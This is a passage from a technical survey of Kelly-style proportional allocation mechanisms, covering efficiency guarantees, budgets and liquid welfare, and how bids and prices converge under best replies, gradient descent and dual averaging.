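Caragiannis and Voudouris's version is easiest to follow when the utilities are known and the capacity is 1. Bidder r's alternative bid is then y_r G_r, where y_r is r's share at the social optimum and G_r is the expected total of the others' bids.

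1. If the others' bids always add up to exactly G_r, this bid wins the share y_r/(1 + y_r), which is at least y_r/2. By concavity, it is worth at least U_r(y_r)/2.
2. If the others' total is random, let q be the probability that it is high enough to push bidder r's share below y_r. The expected utility is then at least (1 − q + q²/2)U_r(y_r), which is again at least U_r(y_r)/2.
3. Bidder r's equilibrium payoff is therefore at least U_r(y_r)/2 − y_r G_r.
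4. Each G_r is at most the expected total of all bids, and the y_r add up to 1. The payoffs together are therefore at least half of the maximum total utility minus the expected total of all bids.
5. Total utility is the sum of payoffs and payments. Adding the payments back leaves at least half of the maximum.

With utilities 3x and 2x, the equilibrium bids are 0.72 and 0.48. Bidder 1's share at the optimum is 1, so its alternative bid is 0.48. That bid would win half the resource for a payoff of 1.02, which is less than its equilibrium payoff of 1.08.

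With private utilities, a bidder does not know its share at the optimum, so the proof uses the expected share given the bidder's own utility. The proof also requires independent utilities, because G_r must not depend on bidder r's utility. Caragiannis and Voudouris could not extend the proof to correlated utilities, though they found no example in which the loss is unbounded.

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, had earlier proved a guarantee of 2 − √3, or about 0.268. The alternative bid in their proof is drawn uniformly between zero and about 0.31 times the utility of the bidder's optimal share. It does not depend on the others' bids, so the argument carries over easily to other settings. They call a mechanism (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the current bids, such alternatives would give the bidders a combined payoff of at least λ times the maximum total utility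 minus μ times the total payments. Every such mechanism has an efficiency ratio of at least λ divided by the larger of 1 and μ, with or without private information.

This kind of argument cannot give a guarantee better than 1/2. In the limiting market with one bidder of slope 1 and very many small bidders of slope just above 1/2, the payoffs add up to about 1/4 and the small bidders pay about 1/4 in total. With μ = 1, the argument requires 1/4 ≥ λ − 1/4, so λ is at most 1/2, although the true ratio in that market is 3/4.

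Caragiannis and Voudouris leave open whether the worst case on one resource is 1/2, 3/4 or something in between. They give an example with a ratio of 0.7154, but in it bidders with private utilities correlate their bids, which a Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not allow.

The same bound of 1/2 holds at coarse correlated equilibria when utilities are known, and these equilibria matter for learning from repeated play. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* therefore goes too far in stating that the welfare guarantees hold only at a Nash equilibrium.

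### Several links

When utilities are known, bidding separately at each link of a network preserves the 3/4 guarantee. Christodoulou and colleagues show that no constant guarantee holds when bidders have private information and concave utilities.

In their example, bidder 1 needs the same amount of each of m links, and its utility is the smallest of its shares. Bidder 2 wants one link, chosen at random, and values it at 1/√m per unit. With 81 links, bidder 2 bids 0.01 on its link at equilibrium, and bidder 1 bids about 0.0011 on each of the 81. Bidder 1 gets only a tenth of the contested link, so having more of the other links adds nothing to its utility. Each bidder's utility is 0.1, for a total of 0.2, whereas giving every link to bidder 1 would yield 1. If bidder 1 knew which link its rival wanted, it could concentrate its money there and receive 0.9 of that link, and the efficiency ratio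 would be 0.91. Without that knowledge, the ratio is 2/(√m + 1), which tends to zero as the number of links grows.

The guarantee of 1/2 holds again if utilities are subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Bidder 1's utility is not subadditive, because half of the links are worth nothing without the other half. For a single resource, every concave utility that is nonnegative at zero is subadditive. Syrgkanis and Tardos's bound for several links assumes a narrower class of utilities, in which having more of one link never raises the marginal utility of another.

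For subadditive utilities, 1/2 is the exact worst case. Christodoulou and colleagues construct two-bidder markets in which the bidders randomize their bids and the ratio approaches 1/2 as the number of resources grows. The same limit applies to any rule in which scaling all bids by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged and each payment depends only on the bidder's own bids. The ratio of 1/2 that Christodoulou and colleagues found for known utilities in the polyhedral environment also comes from subadditive utilities. In their example, one bidder's utility is about 1 for any part of the resource and 2 for all of it, so it is not concave.

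### A budget has its own multiplier

Let c_r be bidder r's budget, the most that it can pay. A price taker now maximises U_r(w_r/p) − w_r subject to w_r ≤ c_r. This constraint has a Lagrange multiplier κ_r ≥ 0, which is zero if the bidder has money left over. A price taker with a positive amount then satisfies

U_r′(x_r) = (1 + κ_r)p,

and a price anticipator satisfies

U_r′(x_r)(1 − x_r/C) = (1 + κ_r)p.

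The multiplier κ_r is the rate at which the bidder's payoff would rise if its budget were larger. When the budget binds, marginal utility exceeds the price even for a price taker, and the gap differs from bidder to bidder.

Suppose bidder 1 in the running example has a budget of 1. If both bidders are price takers, each bids 1, the price is 2, and each gets half of the resource. Bidder 2's marginal utility equals the price, but bidder 1's is 8, so κ_1 = 3. Total utility is −3.47, compared with −2.50 at the social optimum. If both are price anticipators instead, bidder 1 again spends its whole budget and bidder 2 bids 0.618. The price is 1.618, the shares are 0.618 and 0.382, and κ_1 is about 0.53.

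The price-taking equilibrium still solves a concave problem when bidders have budgets. At price p, a bidder buys until its marginal utility falls to p or it has spent its budget c_r, which happens when x_r = c_r/p. The equilibrium therefore maximises the sum of functions whose slopes are the smaller of U_r′(x) and c_r/x, and the price is the multiplier of that problem. A bidder at its budget acts as if its utility were c_r ln x. If every budget binds, the manager divides the resource in proportion to the budgets, whatever the utilities are.

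That multiplier no longer measures the value of capacity. In the example with price takers, each bidder would get half of any extra capacity, so it would be worth (8 + 2)/2 = 5 per unit, but the price is 2. The first welfare theorem fails because its proof assumes that each bidder can afford the amount it would receive in any other allocation.

### Why the efficiency ratio collapses, and liquid welfare

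Because the Kelly mechanism allocates the resource in proportion to bids, a bidder who values it highly but has little money may get only a small share. Suppose bidder 1 has utility 100x and a budget of 0.01, while bidder 2 has utility x and unlimited money. At the Nash equilibrium, bidder 1 bids 0.01 and bidder 2 bids 0.09. Bidder 1 gets a tenth of the resource, and total utility is 10.9 out of a possible 100. If both bidders were price takers, bidder 2 would bid 0.99 and total utility would be only 1.99. As bidder 1's budget shrinks to zero, the ratio of total utility to the maximum falls to 0.01, and a higher slope for bidder 1 would make this limit lower.

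The usual remedy is to change the benchmark. The liquid welfare of an allocation is the sum of the bidders' utilities, each capped at the bidder's budget:

min(U_1(x_1), c_1) + … + min(U_R(x_R), c_R).

Shahar Dobzinski and Renato Paes Leme introduced the term "liquid welfare", and Syrgkanis and Tardos independently proposed the same measure as "effective welfare". *A Bridge between Liquid and Social Welfare in Combinatorial Auctions* (2018) explains the maximum liquid welfare as the most revenue that a seller who knew all utilities and budgets could collect. In the example, that seller would sell bidder 1 a ten-thousandth of the resource for 0.01 and bidder 2 the rest for its full value, collecting about 1.01. Liquid welfare at the Nash equilibrium is 0.01 + 0.9 = 0.91, or about 0.90 of the maximum.

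Switching the benchmark to liquid welfare is also a judgement about whose needs count. Under liquid welfare, a poor bidder's urgent need is valued at one cent if that is all the bidder has, which strengthens the earlier objection that a unit of money is not worth the same to everyone.

If shares are random, liquid welfare caps each bidder's expected utility at its budget, not its utility in each outcome. A bidder with a budget of 1 and an equal chance of utility 2 or 0 therefore contributes 1, whereas capping each outcome would give 0.5. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) uses the same definition for auctions with a finite set of outcomes. In that setting, the optimum must also be taken over randomised outcomes, because otherwise the liquid welfare at equilibrium could exceed it.

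### The Kelly mechanism guarantees half

Syrgkanis and Tardos compared uncapped total utility at equilibrium with the maximum liquid welfare and again obtained the ratio 0.268. Caragiannis and Voudouris raised it to 1/2. A stricter comparison uses liquid welfare on both sides. For that comparison, Caragiannis and Voudouris proved a guarantee of about 0.36 for Bayesian and coarse correlated equilibria on one resource, and Christodoulou and colleagues improved it to about 0.38. Neither bound is known to be exact.

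*The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2017) proves that Nash equilibria in fixed bids achieve exactly 1/2 of the optimal liquid welfare in the worst case. The proof first identifies the worst games, in which one bidder has a linear utility and unlimited money, and every other bidder spends its whole budget. Each of these other bidders has a utility equal to its budget even when it receives nothing, so it adds the same amount to liquid welfare whatever its share.

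Let B be the total of the limited bidders' bids and tB the bid of the unlimited bidder. By the first-order condition, the unlimited bidder's slope must be B(1 + t)². Its share is t/(1 + t), so liquid welfare at equilibrium is B(1 + t + t²). Giving it everything yields B(2 + 2t + t²). The ratio is

(1 + t + t²)/(2 + 2t + t²),

which is always above 1/2 and approaches it as t shrinks to zero.

The ratio for liquid welfare can come just as close to 1/2 when every bidder's utility is zero at a zero share. Suppose bidder 1 has utility x and a budget of 0.0826, which is exactly what it would bid without a budget limit, and bidder 2 has utility 0.1x and unlimited money. Bidder 1 receives 91% of the resource, although its utility from 8.26% would already equal its budget. The ratio for liquid welfare is 0.526, and it tends to 1/2 as the slope of bidder 2's utility shrinks toward zero. The ordinary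 efficiency ratio in the same market is 0.918, so the two measures can differ sharply in either direction.

### Why other rules can hardly do better

Without budgets, rules with personalised prices can reach the social optimum. Caragiannis and Voudouris prove that with budgets, no rule for n bidders can guarantee more than n/(2n − 1) of the maximum liquid welfare. This limit is 2/3 for two bidders and 0.526 for ten, so the Kelly mechanism is almost the best possible when there are many bidders.

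The proof compares two markets in which the manager receives the same bids. In the two-bidder case under Kelly's rule, both bidders in the first market have utility x and unlimited money, so each bids 1/4 and gets half. In the second market, bidder 2 instead has utility 1/2 + x and a budget of 1/2. The added constant does not affect bidder 2's choices, and the budget covers the bid, so the bids and shares stay the same. Liquid welfare is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Giving everything to bidder 1 would yield 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the ratio is 2/3.

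Any other rule has the same problem, because the bidders behave identically in both markets. Richer bids do not help either. *Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* (2020) extends the argument to indivisible items and obtains the same limit when there are many items.

Budgets can also reverse the ranking of rules, as the following worst cases for two bidders show.

| Rule | Efficiency ratio without budgets | Liquid welfare ratio with budgets |
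|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0.828 | 0.500 |
| Sanghavi and Hajek | 0.875 | 0.333 |
| Logarithmic payment, without bluffs | 1 | at most 0.667 |

Caragiannis and Voudouris designed two better rules for two bidders by solving a differential equation for the shares. The first charges each bidder its bid and guarantees 0.558, the most any such rule with concave shares can achieve. The second charges each bidder the ratio of its bid to its rival's and guarantees at least 0.654, close to the limit of 2/3. They do not know whether any rule reaches that limit.

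A manager who knew the budgets could tell the two markets apart, so the limit of n/(2n − 1) would not apply, but even a rule that uses the budgets cannot guarantee more than 3/4 of the optimal liquid welfare. If two bidders each have utility x and a budget of 1, one of them, say the first, gets at most half of the resource. Adding 1 to the second bidder's utility changes no bids, but that bidder now reaches its budget cap without receiving anything. Liquid welfare is then at most 3/2, while giving the whole resource to the first bidder would achieve 2.

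## How bids and prices reach equilibrium

The efficiency results describe markets already at equilibrium, but not how they get there when the manager doesn't know the bidders' utility functions and the bidders don't know one another's. Simple rules for adjusting rates or prices can bring price takers to the social optimum. Price anticipators who bid repeatedly often reach their Nash equilibrium, but this depends on their utilities, how much they change their bids each round, and whether they all use the same method.

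### Senders that respond to a congestion signal

In one of the two classes of algorithm that Kelly, Maulloo and Tan proposed in 1998, each link charges more per unit as its total rate rises. Each sender adjusts its rate to these charges. If sender r is willing to pay w_r and p_r is the sum of the charges on its route, its rate x_r changes at the speed

k(w_r − x_r p_r),

where k is a positive constant. The sender speeds up while its current rate costs less than w_r and slows down when it costs more. The increase is a constant amount per unit of time, and the decrease is proportional to the rate. The Internet's transmission protocol, TCP, already had this "additive increase, multiplicative decrease" pattern. Akhil and Sundaresan (2016), in *Network Utility Maximization Revisited*, describe the 1998 paper as perhaps the first mathematical justification for it.

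To show that the rates settle down, Kelly and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction until the system comes to rest. Here it is

F(x) = the sum of the w_r ln x_r, minus the area under each link's charge curve up to its total rate.

The slope of F in x_r is w_r/x_r − p_r, and the rule moves x_r at k x_r times this slope. F therefore rises at the rate

k × the sum over senders of x_r(w_r/x_r − p_r)²,

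which is positive until every sender with a positive rate pays exactly w_r.

F resembles the objective of the surrogate problem, except that a cost replaces the capacity limit, so the rates settle slightly away from the surrogate solution. Chiang's example is a link that charges nothing up to a total rate of C − ε and (y − C + ε)/ε² per unit at any higher total y. With C = 1, ε = 0.1 and payments of 4 and 1, the total rate settles at 0.952 and the price at 5.25, compared with 1 and 5 in the surrogate solution. With ε = 0.01 they settle at 0.991 and 5.05. Reducing ε further brings them arbitrarily close to 1 and 5.

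If the payments added up to 20 and ε were 0.1, the total rate would settle at 1.084, above the link's capacity. Rates can also exceed capacity before settling at a rest point within it. Akhil and Sundaresan object that a road or a power line cannot carry such rates even briefly.

The rule can get stuck when senders keep updating their payments to x_r U_r′(x_r), the best payment for a price taker that currently receives x_r. A sender with utility ln(1 + x) and a rate of zero pays zero, so its rate stays at zero even if the price is 0.1 and its marginal utility is 1. Dual feasibility fails in this case, as it did in the false equilibrium of Kelly's second theorem.

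Akhil and Sundaresan's own algorithm avoids all three problems. It starts from positive rates within capacity. In each round, the senders update their payments, the network solves the surrogate problem for those payments, and the rates move part of the way towards the solution. The first move covers half of the remaining distance, the next a third, then a quarter, and so on. A point between two feasible allocations is feasible, so the rates never exceed capacity. In the running example, the surrogate solution is always (0.8, 0.2), and bidder 1's rate goes from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.7 and 0.725. Convergence is slow because the fractions shrink, but Akhil and Sundaresan give an example in which the rates never converge if the fraction is constant.

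### Links that adjust prices to excess demand

In the other class of algorithm, the links change their prices and the senders respond. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, derive a rule of this kind from the dual problem, in which the slope of the dual function at any price is capacity minus demand. To minimise the function, a link repeatedly takes a small step against the slope:

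new price = old price + η × (demand − capacity), or zero if this is negative,

where η is the step size. Each sender then chooses the rate that is best for it at the sum of the prices on its route. A link needs to know only its own total traffic, and a sender needs to know only its route price.

Low and Lapsley contrast their approach, in which users choose their rates and pay what the network charges, with Kelly's, in which users choose what to pay and receive the rate the network allocates. The two approaches coincide if each user r gets utility w_r ln x_r from rate x_r, because such a user spends w_r at any price.

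In the running example, demand is 5/p, so the price changes by η(5/p − 1) in each round. The following table starts from a price of 4.

| Step size η | Price in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4.25, 4.43, 4.56, 4.65, … |
| 5 | 4, 5.25, 5.01, 5.00, … |
| 12 | 4, 7, 3.57, 8.37, 3.54, … |

With a step size of 1, the price's distance from 5 eventually shrinks by about a fifth per round. With a step size of 12, each correction is too large, and the price ends up alternating between about 3.55 and 8.45.

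Low and Lapsley prove convergence for small enough steps when utilities are strictly concave and their curvature is bounded away from zero. The permitted step size depends on the curvature, the length of the longest route, and the number of senders sharing the busiest link. They also consider an asynchronous version, in which links and senders act at different times on outdated information. In *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, Karbowski (2002) identified an error that leaves the proof of their second theorem, which covers the asynchronous version, incomplete, and proposed a correction.

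If the price changes continuously, the dual function is the Lyapunov function, and it falls at a rate of η times the square of excess demand. *A Utility Optimization Approach to Network Cache Design* (2016) uses the same argument for a computer cache, where the limited resource is memory.

A queue can do the price calculation by itself. When data arrives faster than a link can send it, the queue grows at exactly the rate of excess demand, so *lecture 25* from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) uses the queue length as the price. The lecture also notes that the stability proofs assume instant feedback. In the running example, when senders respond to the price from T time units earlier, the price returns to 5 after a small disturbance only if ηT is below about 7.85. Above that, the correction comes too late and the price swings grow.

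These algorithms find the multiplier of the welfare problem only if bidders report their true demand at each price. If bidder 1 acts as though its utility were 3 ln x, the price settles at 4 instead of 5 and its payoff rises, just as when it cut its bid from 4 to 3 under Kelly's rule. A bidder that understands the price rule therefore has a reason to act as a price anticipator.

### Best replies with logarithmic utilities

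Suppose now that price anticipators bid in round after round, and in each round a bidder chooses the best bid against the rivals' total from the previous round. With capacity 1, utility a ln x and a rival total of s, the slope of the payoff in the bid w is as/(w(w + s)) − 1. Setting it to zero gives w² + sw − as = 0, so the best reply is

w = (−s + √(s² + 4as))/2.

The following table starts the running example at the price-taking bids.

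| Round | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Price | Bidder 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 2.39 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 2.15 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 2.03 | 0.665 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 2.01 | 0.668 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.667 |

Most of the fall in price happens in one round. Near the equilibrium, an error in bidder 2's bid changes bidder 1's next bid by 0.8 times as much, and an error in bidder 1's bid changes bidder 2's next bid by 0.125 times as much. Errors therefore shrink to a tenth of their size every two rounds.

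*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* proves that simultaneous best replies converge for any number of bidders with utilities a_r ln x. The proof requires a minimum bid, which with n bidders must exceed

(√n − 1)²/(√n(n − 1))

times the largest a_r. This keeps the rivals' total high enough that every error shrinks from one round to the next. In the running example the threshold is about 0.49, less than either equilibrium bid. The paper states that the threshold falls in proportion to 1/n, but the formula falls only in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 bidders it is still about 8% of the largest a_r.

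Bids converge even without this minimum bid. With logarithmic utilities, a player's best reply rises with the rivals' total bid, but by a smaller percentage. So if every bid is within a factor of 3 of its equilibrium value, as in round 0 of the table, every best reply is within a smaller factor. The largest factor falls from 3 to 1.24, 1.09 and 1.02 over the next three rounds. The same argument works from any positive starting bids, so the factor always tends to 1.

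### Bidders who take small steps

A bidder may prefer to adjust gradually. The 2026 paper studies two standard methods from machine learning, both of which use only the slope of the bidder's own payoff:

- In online gradient descent, the bidder moves its last bid in the direction of the slope, by a step size times the slope. With a step size of 1, the price-taking bids (4, 1) become (3.2, 0.8).
- In dual averaging, the bidder adds up all the slopes it has seen so far and bids a multiple of the sum.

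Both methods keep the bid between the bidder's minimum and its budget. Unlike best replies, both are guaranteed to be "no-regret" with suitable step sizes, meaning that over many rounds the bidder's average payoff is at least about as good as that of the best fixed bid in hindsight, whatever the rivals do.

The convergence proofs depend on a property that J. B. Rosen introduced in 1965, called diagonal strict concavity or monotonicity. For logarithmic utilities and a capacity of 1, it follows from a short calculation. Bidder r's slope is a_r(1/w_r − 1/W) − 1, where W is the total of the bids. Let w* be the equilibrium bids, W* their total, d_r = w_r − w_r* and D the sum of the d_r. Multiply each bidder's slope at w by d_r/a_r and add the results. Because the slopes are zero at equilibrium, the sum is

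D²/(W W*) − the sum over bidders of d_r²/(w_r w_r*).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that D² is at most the sum of d_r²/(w_r w_r*) times the sum of w_r w_r*. With two or more positive bids, the sum of w_r w_r* is less than W W*, so the expression is negative unless w = w*. At the price-taking bids (4, 1), it is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6. The slopes therefore, on balance, point back towards the equilibrium, and small steps along them reduce a weighted distance to it. No other set of positive bids can be an equilibrium, because its slopes would all be zero, making the sum zero instead of negative.

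The paper derives a test of this property for more general utilities and payment rules. The test only requires a formula in the bidders' shares to stay below 1. For logarithmic utilities under Kelly's rule, the formula is the square of the sum of the squared shares, and its value is 0.31 at the equilibrium of the running example.

When all bidders use gradient descent, their bids converge to the equilibrium if the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. Each bidder may multiply the common step sizes by its own constant. Step sizes proportional to 1/t in round t meet both conditions. Step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the usual choice for no-regret guarantees, narrowly fail the second because the sum of their squares grows logarithmically.

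The guarantee for dual averaging is weaker. It concerns the sum in the calculation above with its sign reversed, which is 0.6 at the bids (4, 1). The average of this quantity over T rounds is at most a constant divided by √T. Individual rounds can be worse than the average, and the constant grows as the minimum bid shrinks. A variant that weights each round's slope by that round's step size does converge to the equilibrium.

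### Simulations

The paper also reports simulations of 2, 10 and 20 bidders with utilities a_r ln x, averaged over ten runs of 3,000 rounds from random starting bids. Bids had to lie between 1 and 400. In one set of runs every a_r was 100, and in the others a_r fell by 5 or 10 from one bidder to the next, but never below 1. The table shows how many rounds passed before the distance between the bids and the best replies to them fell below 0.00001.

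| Method | 2 equal bidders | 10 equal bidders | 20 equal bidders | 10 bidders, a_r falling by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies | 15 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Gradient descent, shrinking steps | 37 | 19 | 20 | 533 |
| Gradient descent, fixed steps | 122 | 240 | 252 | 185 |
| Dual averaging, fixed steps | 195 | 311 | 330 | 253 |
| Weighted variant of dual averaging | 1,682 | 2,291 | 2,361 | 1,604 |

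Dual averaging with shrinking steps never reached the threshold within 3,000 rounds in these markets, although its average payoffs were close to those with fixed steps. The paper describes the overall effect of unequal utilities as limited, but for gradient descent with shrinking steps and ten bidders, they raised the number of rounds needed from 19 to 533.

Best replies converge faster with more bidders because, with n equal bidders and logarithmic utilities, each round divides an error shared by all bidders by n + 1 near the equilibrium. The error shrinks to a third with two bidders and to a twenty-first with 20. These simulations use a minimum bid of 1, far below the convergence theorem's threshold, which is between 12 and 17 for equal bidders. They therefore support the argument that best replies converge even when the minimum bid is below that threshold.

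Results were less regular when ten equal bidders used different methods. When nine bidders chose best replies and one used gradient descent or dual averaging, the tenth bidder's bids kept oscillating, and its payoff repeatedly dropped well below the equilibrium level. When best repliers made up 10% or 80% of the bidders, the bids seemed to settle, but not at the Nash equilibrium. These bids must still have been drifting or alternating slightly, because under any of these methods a bid that stays constant permanently is a best reply, so if all the bids had stopped, they would have formed the equilibrium. Mixtures of gradient descent and dual averaging converged when each method had at least 20% of the bidders and oscillated when one had only 10%.

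Average payoffs changed little. On a scale from 0 to 1, they stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 in every mixture, compared with about 0.655 at the Nash equilibrium. Bidders who chose best replies always earned slightly more than the equilibrium payoff.

### Linear utilities

Best replies reach equilibrium less reliably when utilities are linear. With a capacity of 1, a bidder with utility ax replies to a rival total of s with √(as) − s, or with zero if s is at least a. This reply rises with s only while s is below a/4 and then falls, so the percentage argument used for logarithmic utilities does not apply.

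*Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) studies bidders who choose best replies one at a time. Two identical bidders converge extremely fast, because each move roughly squares the error. If both have utility x and one bids 0.2, the next two replies are 0.2472 and 0.24999, and the equilibrium bid is 0.25. With three or more identical bidders moving in random order, bids also converge quickly with high probability.

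Even two bidders may never converge if they are different. Near the equilibrium, two successive replies multiply an error by (a_1 − a_2)²/(4a_1 a_2) in size. For slopes of 3 and 2 this is 1/24, but it exceeds 1 when one slope is more than about 5.83 times the other. Suppose the slopes are 10 and 1, and a bidder that faces no rival bids 0.0001. Starting from bidder 1's bid of 0.0001, the two bidders in turn bid

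0.0001, 0.0099, 0.305, 0.247, 1.325, 0.

Bidder 2 drops out at the end of the cycle because bidder 1's bid of 1.325 exceeds bidder 2's value for the whole resource. Bidder 1 then has no rival and returns to a bid of 0.0001, and the cycle starts again.

Moving only part of the way towards the best reply can prevent such cycles. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, let each bid change continuously, at a speed equal to its distance from the best reply. Their Lyapunov function V is the total regret, the sum of what each bidder could gain by switching immediately to its best reply. They prove that V falls at a rate of at least V, so less than 1% of it remains after five units of time. The result holds for any mix of slopes and for bidders whose costs are convex in their bids.

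Elkind and colleagues prove that bids updated in discrete rounds converge if there is a positive minimum bid and the steps are small enough. In the example with slopes of 10 and 1, moving halfway to the best reply each round shrinks small errors by about 13%. The steps must get smaller as the number of bidders grows. If ten identical bidders with linear utilities all jump to their best replies at once, a small error shared by all their bids grows fourfold, and they converge only if they move less than 40% of the way. With logarithmic utilities, the same jump divides the error by 11.

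Elkind and colleagues also prove convergence for fictitious play, in which each bidder replies to the average of its rivals' past bids, again with a positive minimum bid. The 2026 paper cites an earlier theorem by Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav for linear utilities: if every bidder uses a no-regret method, each one's average payoff converges to its payoff at the Nash equilibrium. Bidders may use different no-regret methods, but the theorem does not imply that their bids settle.

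### Conditions the proofs leave out

In all these methods, bidders respond to their rivals' bids without trying to influence those bids. But bidders who expect to meet many times could collude on very low bids by threatening to return to the equilibrium bids if anyone breaks the arrangement. The prediction that bids converge to the one-round equilibrium therefore applies to short-sighted bidders.

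The proofs also assume that utilities and the set of bidders stay fixed while bids adjust. Elkind and colleagues warn that bids may not converge if bidders follow the continuous rule but change their relative speeds arbitrarily. They leave open the case where each bidder has its own constant speed and the case of discrete rounds without a minimum bid.

Finally, each bidder needs to learn the total of its rivals' bids after every round. Under Kelly's rule, a bidder can calculate this total from its own bid and share, but in a lottery contest, such as Bitcoin mining, a contestant may learn only whether it won. Elkind and colleagues list learning from this win-or-lose feedback as an open problem.
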